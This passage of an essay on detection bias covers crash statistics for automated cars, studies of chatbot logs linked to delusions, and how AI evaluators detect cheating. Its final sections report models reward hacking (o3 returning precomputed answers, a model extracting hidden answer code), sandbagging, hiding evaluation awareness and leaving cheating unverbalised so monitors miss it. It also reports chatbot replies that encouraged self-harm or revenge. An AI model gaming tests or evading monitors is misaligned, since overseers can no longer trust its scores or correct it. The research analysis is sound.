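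Some cars send data to the manufacturer over a mobile connection (telemetry), and operators of driverless taxis watch their fleets closely. But most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a maker without good telemetry may never hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Even then, the owner may not mention that the driving system was on. Suppose two makers each have 100 reportable crashes. If one learns of 90 through telemetry and the other hears about 15 from customers, the first will appear six times as dangerous.

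Makers can also be slow to learn of fatal crashes. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, describes two that involved BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of one in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of one in Philadelphia when federal investigators contacted it a month later. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash information. Consumer Reports wants any maker that is technically able to detect its crashes to be required to find and report them. This would reduce the advantage that makers now gain from not looking for crashes.

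### Counts by maker

When NHTSA first published the data in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 Level 2 crashes and Honda for 90. Teslas send crash data automatically, while Honda relied largely on customers to report crashes. If owners of both makes had used the systems for the same number of miles, the 1/s limit means that better detection could explain the whole difference only if Honda had missed at least two thirds of its crashes. That is plausible given its reliance on customer reports. But nobody published the miles driven with each system engaged, so equal mileage is an assumption.

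For automated driving systems, the most useful counts come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body funded by American car insurers. Its researchers read 736 reports of crashes between July 2021 and December 2024 and picked out the crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Carrier Management (2026) gives the results by company.

| Company | Crashes a person would probably report | Miles driven |
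|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 89, of which 64 without a human driver | About 50 million without a human driver |
| Cruise | 50 | Not available |
| Zoox | 10 | Not available |
| All others | 10 | Not available |

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the highest count, but the table doesn't show whether its cars crash more often than those of Cruise or Zoox. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. Several organisations have asked it to, but it declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It regards the order as a way to spot defects early, not to compare companies, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. That is a reasonable way to find defects, but the public could mistake the counts for a safety ranking.

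The crash reports and mileage figures for Tesla's robotaxis don't cover the same trips. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI and then edited, says that NHTSA's file contains 43 reports, up from 22 in July 2026, and that Tesla claims more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October. Dividing the reports by the mileage gives about 14 per million miles, but that rate is meaningless because the reports include crashes with a safety monitor in the car, while the mileage excludes all trips with a monitor.

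Local totals have similar problems. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) counted 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025, and 186 in 2026 up to early October. The fleet grew over this period, and the reporting rules changed in mid-2025. The Waymo was stopped in 82 of the 186 crashes in 2026. Under the old rules, the 2026 total would probably have been higher, because companies would also have had to report minor knocks to stationary cars. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that crashes per mile fell as the fleet expanded.

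### Late reports and lost signals

Good telemetry doesn't guarantee complete reports. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit, AQ25002, after it noticed that Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla in September, lists about 120 such reports. At the time, Tesla had to report a crash within one or five days of learning about it, depending on how serious the crash was.

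NHTSA sent Tesla a revised *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) in October. By then, it understood that some of the data sources Tesla used to identify reportable crashes had not been working as intended, and that Tesla had started reviewing older data. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had finished that review, whether faulty communication modules in the cars had delayed other reports, and what the company did when a customer's complaint did not match its telemetry. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. These questions don't establish that Tesla broke the rules.

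As in the example of the four AI companies, counting crashes by report date would make such a backlog look like a jump in crashes. NHTSA's public files give the month of each crash, so analysts can avoid this error for crashes that Tesla eventually reported, but they can't correct for crashes it never found.

In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal argue that a violent enough crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla acknowledges in its own safety report that damage to a car's communication systems can affect which events it captures. If so, telemetry could record minor crashes well and miss some of the worst.

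People usually learn of a fatal crash from the police or the news, but they may not learn that the driving system was on, because that information is often only in the car's data. The count of deaths with the system on can therefore be too low. If 10 people die in crashes with the system on and investigators can establish this for only six, the other four deaths are counted in the comparison group, which also makes ordinary driving look more dangerous than it is.

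The senators also criticised how Tesla calculates its safety claims for Full Self-Driving, which is a Level 2 system despite its name. Drawing on a Reuters investigation, they wrote that Tesla compared airbag crashes in its own cars with crashes in federal data in which a vehicle was towed. Airbags don't deploy in many of the crashes that lead to towing, so this comparison would make Teslas look safer even if they crashed just as often. Tesla also counts a crash only if the system was on within five seconds of it, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If the car does something dangerous and the driver takes control ten seconds before impact, Tesla's figures leave out the crash. NHTSA's longer window, however, includes some crashes in which the system played no part. Some of Tesla's choices could be defended individually, but comparing airbag crashes with towed cars is an error.

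### Do driverless cars crash less than people do?

The difference in detection is even larger between driverless cars and human drivers. A driverless car's cameras can record a scrape in a car park, while two drivers who scrape each other may drive off without reporting it. CBT News reports an IIHS estimate that half of human drivers' property-damage crashes and a third of their injury crashes go unreported.

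Researchers can scale up the human figures to allow for unreported crashes. If half of the property-damage crashes are missing, they multiply the recorded number by 2, and if a third of the injury crashes are missing, they multiply by 1.5. The comparison with driverless cars depends heavily on the estimate of how many crashes are missing. Suppose police record 4 property-damage crashes per million miles for human drivers, and a driverless fleet reports 6. The true human figure is 8 if half of the human crashes are missing, which would make the driverless cars safer, but about 5.3 if only a quarter are missing, which would make them more dangerous.

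IIHS excluded minor driverless crashes instead of adjusting the human figures. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it reported that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

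The correction makes a large difference. Of the 736 reports, 22% passed the IIHS test. If the same share applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, the 64 that passed would have come from about 300 reports, or roughly 6 per million miles. Someone who compared that rate with the human figure of 4.06 would conclude that Waymo's cars crashed almost 50% more often than people did.

The result depends heavily on the correction, but the researchers are unlikely to have wrongly excluded enough crashes to produce the whole difference. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes in 50 million miles. The researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 139 crashes, more than twice as many as they kept. The human figure also leaves out crashes that people should have reported to the police but didn't, which makes Waymo look worse by comparison.

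Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but by only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than human drivers', but Jacobs says Waymo was still testing there and had driven few miles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. If police there record fewer minor crashes, human drivers will seem safer than they are. Counts of injury crashes should depend less on how police record crashes, and for those the overall difference was larger, at 81%.

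### Waymo's own studies and insurance claims

Waymo has published several comparisons. One, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo funded the study and its employees wrote it. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% less frequent than in the human benchmark, and crashes with suspected serious injuries were 85% less frequent. The researchers increased the human injury figures by nearly half to allow for unreported crashes. This adjustment can't explain the result for pedestrians, because the reduction would still be about 88% without it.

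They made no such adjustment for serious injuries and airbag deployments, since few of those go unrecorded. Counting only these crashes reduces detection bias but leaves far fewer to count, so the estimates are less precise. Estimates for deaths are the least precise. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet as safe as the average driver would be expected to have fewer than one in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied. More recently, Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported the company's own claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

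Insurance claims depend less on telemetry or the police, because a claim begins when somebody asks for money. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to produce about 78 and 26 over the same distance. These are liability claims, so they mostly exclude crashes that were clearly someone else's fault. People may be more willing to claim against a large company than against another driver, but that would inflate Waymo's count. The study's team came from Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, so it is not independent, and two injury claims are very few. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, still wants better data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs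 of claims before insurers price automated driving differently.

The remaining doubts are mostly about confounding. Jacobs notes that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Lower speeds make injuries less likely whoever is driving. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. But unequal detection cannot easily explain Waymo's advantage, because Waymo's crashes are more likely to be recorded than human drivers' crashes.

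Nobody can yet repeat the IIHS comparison for every company. It requires mileage, which only Waymo supplied, and a written description of each crash, which companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential. According to the senators' letter, only Tesla regularly makes that request. Reading the descriptions one by one is also slow, and *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS results, calls the method unsustainable as the number of crashes grows.

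## Do chatbot features cause the harms found in conversations read after someone was hurt?

In 2024, the public learned that a 14-year-old boy had died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot character on Character.AI. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children and attributed this one mainly to overreliance or a misleadingly human-like design.

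After a suicide or a delusional episode, relatives, lawyers or researchers who read the person's chat logs often find constant flattery and very long sessions, and sometimes a memory function or a voice mode. Hardly anyone reads unharmed users' logs in the same way, and nobody has published figures on how often these features appear among people who came to no harm. IIHS, by contrast, could compare Waymo's crashes with the miles its cars had driven. Jiao and colleagues looked for design failures only in incidents already reported as harmful or potentially harmful, and they describe the links they found as associations, not causes.

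### What the missing column could change

Suppose researchers read the logs of 20 users who had a delusional episode and find that the chatbot heavily flattered 18 of them. The table below uses invented numbers, and these 20 users fill only its first column.

| | Harmed users | 1,000 unharmed users, if chatbots flatter 90% of them | 1,000 unharmed users, if chatbots flatter 30% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
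| Heavy flattery | 18 | 900 | 300 |
| Little flattery | 2 | 100 | 700 |
| Odds ratio | | 1 | 21 |

The same 18 cases are consistent with both no association and a 21-fold increase in the odds. If chatbots flattered 97% of unharmed users, the odds ratio would be about 0.3 and flattery would look protective.

The first column can be misleading too. Relatives are more likely to open the chat history of someone who talked to a chatbot every night than that of someone who used it for recipes. Suppose 50 heavy users and 50 light users have a delusional episode, and relatives report the logs of 30 heavy users and 5 light ones. Heavy users then make up 86% of the known cases instead of half. Sensitivity is 60% for heavy users and 10% for light users, a ratio of 6, so if half of all unharmed users are heavy users, even a study with perfect controls would find a false sixfold association.

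People also search a harmed person's chat log more thoroughly than other logs, as investigators did with the histories of the thyroid cancer patients Sackett described. A lawyer who reads every message will find things that a quick look would miss.

### Logs from people who blame a chatbot

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They recruited participants through a survey about chatbots and unintended harm, and through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them. Journalists referred some participants. The study did not include a comparison group of unharmed users.

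A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories, six of which counted as sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. The chatbot told users in 37.5% of its messages that they or their ideas had grand significance.

It is hard to know how unusual this is without a comparison. One of the six categories covers summarising what the user has just said, which chatbots do in all sorts of conversations. Claims of grand significance are probably rare when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, but they may be common when people discuss their own theories of physics, even if those people never become deluded.

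The way the researchers chose the logs also made some findings more likely. They excluded logs with no sign of delusions, and they counted a chatbot's claims to be conscious as delusional content. This may partly explain why the chatbot claimed emotions or sentience in all but one of the 19 logs. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats, but that was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, so it would account for many of the cases even if it was no worse than other models.

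Moore and colleagues compared messages within the logs and found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romantic talk may keep people chatting, or people who are already attached to a chatbot may both talk romantically and stay longer. Every participant had reported harm, so the comparison is only about conversation length and can't show whether romantic talk makes harm more likely.

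Existing collections of ordinary chats can't easily supply the missing controls. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, notes that general-use collections don't capture the topics and emotional dynamics found in vulnerable people's conversations.

### Did the flattery or the delusion come first?

The flattery in a chat log depends partly on what the user wrote. In Moore and colleagues' data, a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within three messages if the user had just done so. Similarly, a man who already believes he is a prophet will make more grandiose claims for a sycophantic chatbot to agree with. His delusion can increase the flattery in the log, even if the flattery also strengthens the delusion.

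Long sessions can also result from illness. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the less obvious harms of chatbots, and notes that they may come before a breakdown. But poor sleep and withdrawal are also common early signs of psychosis, and someone awake all night has more time to chat. This would be protopathic bias, as with the women who took oestrogen for bleeding that a tumour had caused.

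Individual case reports sometimes show the order of events. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment, so the heavy chatbot use can't have caused the start of his illness, but it could have made him harder to treat. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

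### Psychiatric records in Denmark

Medical records can include people who never blamed a chatbot. The Danish study *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* looked for signs of harm in the records of about 54,000 patients at a large psychiatric service. According to PsyPost, the researchers searched doctors' notes for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and identified 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsening delusions, in 11 patients.

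These numbers don't give the risk of using a chatbot. The 38 patients are 30% of the 126, but doctors probably mention chatbots mostly when a patient's use worries them. The 38 are 0.07% of the 54,000, but many of those patients may never have used a chatbot, and others may have used one without telling their doctor. Patients whose notes don't mention chatbots therefore can't serve as an unexposed comparison group.

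Aarhus University's *New research* reports that notes describing potential harm to patients became clearly more frequent over time. The increase may mean that more patients were harmed, but more patients were probably using chatbots, and doctors may have become more likely to ask about them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor who worked on the study, thinks chatbots contribute significantly to delusions and urges caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. He suggested in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that many users, and especially relatives, have since contacted him with accounts of harm. People who write to a researcher known for this concern are not a representative sample of users, but his advice can be sensible even if nobody knows how large the effect is.

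The OECD's incident monitor later listed the study's findings as an incident, with the claim that chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health and even suicides. The entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), cites the study as its source, but the researchers had looked only for notes compatible with harm. Counting the entry as further evidence of causation would count the same notes twice.

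### Estimates from ordinary traffic

Developers can study conversations without first selecting people who came to harm. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That could be more than a million people, but the estimate doesn't show whether chatbots made them more or less suicidal, or had no effect.

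Anthropic's researchers and outside colleagues examined 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations with its chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will give someone false beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. One language model discarded irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. In 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, they found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. In 0.048%, they found signs that the user had adopted a false belief.

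These figures can't fairly fill the missing column. Severe distortion seems rare in the ordinary conversations, but that study rated single conversations with Claude. Moore and colleagues, who found similar behaviour to be common, labelled messages from months of chats, mostly with ChatGPT, and used different definitions. About 40% of the Claude conversations were also about software development, where users seldom express delusions that a chatbot could confirm. It would be fairer to compare the people in Moore and colleagues' logs with people who also brought strange ideas to a chatbot but came to no harm.

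Sharma and colleagues compared conversations within their sample and found that signs of actual distortion were more common when users were vulnerable or emotionally attached to Claude. However, the same model rated both the user's state and the distortion from the same transcript, so a distressed tone could have raised both ratings. Long conversations also give users more time to mention that they acted on a false belief, which makes distortion easier to detect. The researchers could not follow users across conversations and had no information about their later health.

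These results also suggest that collections of self-reported cases miss many people. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief received more approval than average. People who are pleased with such a conversation are unlikely to join a support group for people harmed by chatbots.

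In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common during 2025. Claude may have changed, but users may also have become more willing to disclose personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

### Randomly assigning voice or text

If researchers assign a feature at random, users' mental health can't determine who gets it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. This made nine groups, with about 109 people in each if they were equal in size.

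All participants answered questions about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, so a problem could enter the data without a relative noticing it first. The trial found no significant effect of either the mode or the type of conversation on any of the four outcomes.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. OpenAI calls this a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Heavy use may make people lonely, or people may use chatbots more because they are already lonely.

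The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), found no significant effect of using voice rather than text when it compared the groups as the researchers had assigned them. After adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, it found less loneliness, dependence and problematic use with voice. But the mode may itself affect how long people talk. If voice encouraged longer sessions and those sessions did harm, the adjustment would remove that harm from the comparison. Cohen and colleagues faced a similar problem when they adjusted for prostate size after finasteride had changed it. Comparing the groups as assigned avoids this problem.

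The trial also did not measure dependence and problematic use until the end of the first week, so its starting values would already include any effect that appeared in the first few days.

### Why the trial can't rule out a rare harm

A feature could leave average loneliness unchanged and still cause a delusional episode in one user in a thousand. Suppose voice raised the four-week risk of an episode tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. With about 654 people using voice and 327 using text, the chance that nobody in the trial had an episode would be about 50%. Researchers would need about 11,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. They would need about 235,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting a doubling from 1 in 10,000.

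The four-week trial may also have been too short, since some users in Moore and colleagues' study exchanged tens of thousands of messages over several months. The trial did not vary flattery, memory or claims of sentience, so its result provides little evidence about the features people most often blame after reading the logs.

Moore and colleagues cite a later paper on flattery itself, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Judging by its title, it is closer to the question, although dependence is very different from psychosis. Moore and colleagues also cite a trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. That trial compared a whole product with no treatment, so it can't show which features help or harm.

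### How much can the cases show?

The logs contain the chatbot's replies, so they are more informative than a record that a patient took a drug. One user in Moore and colleagues' study wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge. Among replies to 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, 56.4% discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help, but 9.9% encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Replies that encourage or facilitate violence or self-harm are failures even if chatbots give the same replies to people who come to no harm.

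There is also a plausible way for sycophancy to cause harm. Psychological models of psychosis suggest that a strange idea is more likely to harden into a delusion if other people accept it uncritically, and a sycophantic chatbot can agree with it uncritically at any hour. Even *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, which stresses that delusions take their content from the surrounding culture, gives an example of a chatbot reinforcing a user's grandiose delusions. It contrasts this with a safer reply that acknowledges the user's distress but offers other explanations and encourages the user to seek help.

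The number of cases is much less informative. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. If 20 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year (a figure chosen for illustration), about 160,000 of those users would have one even if chatbots had no effect. Many would have talked to ChatGPT about their delusions, so coincidence alone could produce far more than 19 disturbing logs. But if chatbots raised the number of episodes by 10%, there would be 16,000 more, and someone reading a collection of logs could not tell them from the other 160,000.

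### Reading the logs of both groups

A case-control study could supply the missing comparison with other users. Researchers would have to choose cases regardless of whether anyone blamed a chatbot, for example by including every chatbot user admitted to hospital with a first psychotic episode in one region. The controls should be a random sample of users from the same region and period. If a safety filter flags flattering conversations more often, controls taken from flagged conversations would overrepresent flattery, just as the D&C controls in the oestrogen dispute overrepresented oestrogen users.

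Researchers would then read logs from equal periods, ending before the harmed group's first symptoms, without knowing which users were harmed. They should take the model version and the memory and voice settings from the company's records. These are less likely than the wording of the replies to depend on the user's mental state, although users choose some settings themselves. Matching users by hours of use could hide the effect of a feature that does harm by keeping people online.

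If half of unharmed users had a feature that doubled the odds of harm, a study of about 135 harmed and 135 unharmed users would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A feature that almost everyone has would be much harder to study. If chatbots flatter nearly all users, researchers would have to compare how much flattery each person received.

The main obstacle would probably be getting the data. Hospitals have the diagnoses and companies have the logs. Unharmed users have little reason to hand over private conversations, and those who agree may use chatbots differently from those who refuse. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised data with independent researchers, including data on worrying patterns of use that did not lead to reported harm.

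## How do evaluation findings depend on which transcripts are read, and by whom?

People who test AI models before release have an advantage over people who study chat logs after someone has been hurt. They choose the tasks, give every model the same ones, and keep a transcript of everything each model wrote and did. But a large evaluation produces far more transcripts than people can read, so the rate of misbehaviour that evaluators publish depends partly on how they choose which ones to read.

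Evaluators usually choose which transcripts to read in stages. Automatic flags, such as a keyword or an odd score, pick out some runs. A second AI model, called a judge or monitor, rates transcripts for signs of misbehaviour, and people then read some of those it rates as suspicious. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the version used by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. Three reviewer models each receive the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat on that test, the run's score and information about the intended solution. Each rates its confidence that the model cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports a detection if the average is at least 5.

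The human stage is needed because cheating is usually rare. In tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of bad runs at a setting that also flagged 5% of harmless ones. If 7 runs in 1,000 involve cheating, such a monitor will flag about 56, and only about six of those will involve cheating. People can throw out the 50 false alarms, but they won't find the seventh case unless they also read runs the monitor didn't flag.

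### Reading only the flagged runs

METR measured those monitors on MALT, which METR (2025) built for this purpose from 10,919 transcripts of 21 models. To find natural examples of misbehaviour, its staff looked for unusual scores, searched for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and had a model classify some transcripts. People read every run that METR labelled as misbehaviour, but nobody thoroughly checked 8,229 of the runs it presumed harmless.

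METR expects about 6% of those 8,229 labels to be wrong, or roughly 490 runs. It had found at most 184 natural examples of any problem behaviour, so the unread runs may contain more than twice as many. METR therefore warns against treating the frequency of examples in MALT as a base rate. Comparing models would also be risky, because a keyword search is more likely to find a model that writes "this is a hack" than one that makes the same change to the code without comment.

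Reading a random sample of unflagged runs shows what the flags miss, but a small sample may not be enough. In 2025 METR wrote a classifier for cheating, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 queries METR had made to o3, an OpenAI model. OpenAI then shared the 15 most suspicious cases and ten chosen at random from the rest. Even if all ten had been clean, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of remaining queries with cheating would have been about 26%, or about 700 queries.

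Some problems don't show in any single transcript. A person who splits a harmful project across many conversations may look innocent in each. DebugML developed Meerkat, a tool that searches whole collections of transcripts, and reports that it detected safety violations significantly better than the monitors it was compared with.

### Looking for cheating only when the score is surprisingly high

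A very high score is an obvious reason to suspect cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR staff used such scores to spot possible reward hacking on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Reward hacking here means getting a high score by exploiting the test instead of solving the problem. In one example, o3 had to write a fast program, but the program it wrote found the answer the scoring software had already calculated and returned it.

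METR's staff first read the runs with surprisingly high scores. In the three groups of tasks where this revealed cheating, they then read every run and found far more cheating, because many attempts had failed and hadn't produced high scores. Checking only high scores will therefore make a model whose attempts to cheat usually fail look more honest than one whose attempts usually succeed.

On another set of tasks, HCAST, many runs can only pass or fail, so no score stands out. METR used a monitor to flag HCAST runs and then read the flagged ones. It found cheating in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring program, because the tasks were harder, or because the software around the model was different.

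The two rates also come from different search methods, so detection bias could explain some of the gap. By the 1/s limit, though, better detection on RE-Bench could explain all of it only if the monitor missed almost 98% of the cheating on HCAST. When METR tried both methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, the score check found three cases of cheating, and the monitor found two of those three plus two others. These counts are tiny, and the monitor may have worked less well on HCAST, but there is no sign of a 98% miss rate, so most of the gap is probably real.

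CAISI also found that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a secret string, all 14 models tried at least once to guess the string, and CAISI never saw a guess succeed. Whether a guess counts as cheating depends on the definition. METR faced a similar decision about runs in which the model tried to read an answer file that did not exist, and it counted them. Two organisations can therefore publish different cheating rates for the same model even if both read every transcript.

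### When only some models have readable reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. Some developers let outside testers read all of it, while others withhold some or all. If a behaviour is visible only in the reasoning, a model whose reasoning testers can read will look worse than one that behaves just as badly but whose reasoning they can't read.

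A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) used a judge to flag reasoning in which a model treated the interaction as an evaluation. For 11 of 15 models, the rate was below 5% in every condition, but these figures count only awareness that a model put into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines cases in which a model internally registers that it is in a test but does not write this down.

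Suppose two models each recognise a test in 20% of runs, and say so whenever they write out their reasoning. If one writes reasoning in 90% of runs and the other in 30%, a judge will find awareness in 18% of the first model's runs and 6% of the second's. Counting only runs with reasoning gives the correct 20% for both.

This correction has the same weakness as counting harms per conversation read in the chatbot example. Some models vary how much they write from one action to the next. If a strange task makes a model both reason at greater length and suspect a test, the runs with reasoning will overstate how often the model recognises tests in general.

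Findings also depend on the judge's instructions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared two judges' scores for the same reasoning by the model Olmo3 Think. In about 95% of their disagreements, one judge gave a near-maximum awareness score to reasoning about a persona or the task that never mentioned a test, while the other followed a stricter rubric that excluded such reasoning. Under the looser judge, a model that writes a lot about the role it is playing would appear highly aware of being tested.

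Access to the reasoning seems to matter less for detecting cheating. METR's monitors needed it to detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but it made little difference for reward hacking. METR suspects this is because reward hacking leaves evidence in the code, while sandbagging often leaves none in the output. All the sandbagging examples came from one model that METR had told to underperform, so uninstructed sandbagging could be different.

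*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study of cheating in hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tried to cheat in some runs and that models often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the specific action that counted as cheating. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of the analysis of reasoning because it did not have full access to theirs.

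Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that AISI tested five models with 475 runs each. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026), a summary of press coverage, gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Missing reasoning normally makes cheating harder to find, so it probably doesn't explain GPT-5.4's higher rate and may have hidden part of the difference. Better detection in GPT-5.4's runs could explain the whole gap only if the monitor missed at least 45% of Mythos Preview's cheating attempts.

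AISI calls its rates lower bounds. To estimate how much the monitor missed, it tested the monitor on cheating that people had identified by hand. If people and monitors tend to overlook the same subtle cases, this test will overstate the monitor's sensitivity.

### What the judge is told about the run

An AI judge that can identify the model it is grading could search some models' transcripts more thoroughly than others, just as doctors who know about a patient's exposure may look harder for disease, which Sackett called diagnostic suspicion bias.

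Researchers can test for this by giving a judge the same text under different labels. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) puts "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of identical answers, and *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attributes answers at random to a human, an AI model, an expert or an unknown source. Because the text stays the same, any consistent difference in scores must come from the label.

In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), judges scored 90 texts 12 times under each label, with the label in the filename. They slightly preferred texts labelled as written by a human over those labelled as written by an AI model, and often scored texts without an informative label lower than either. The effect of a label also varied from text to text, often by more than the average preference. A judge could therefore show no bias on average and still score particular transcripts unfairly.

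These experiments measured how judges rated the quality of a piece of work. They don't show whether a judge looking for cheating would be harsher on a model with a reputation for it, although that seems plausible.

The obvious remedy is blind grading, in which evaluators remove names and other identifying details before the judge sees the transcript, but this may not hide the source completely. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models each made 30 selections from a list, and a simple statistical classifier identified the right model from the selections alone in 50.7% of cases, against 10% by chance. Whether judges use such clues is a separate question.

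Withholding information from a reviewer can also make it less accurate. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its reviewer models had difficulty determining whether a run had succeeded, so CAISI began giving them the score. They also raised fewer false alarms when given a description of the intended solution. However, a reviewer that is told a run succeeded may look harder for cheating in it, and more capable models would then receive more scrutiny because they succeed more often. CAISI could check this by having the reviewers grade the same transcripts with and without the score.

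### Finding cheating and deciding how to score it

In June 2026, METR published a review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR had tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

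METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates use the same transcripts and the same detected cases, so they differ only because of the scoring. The right scoring method depends on whether the aim is to measure how well the model solves tasks within the rules or how often it gets a passing result by any means, so better detection would not settle the choice.

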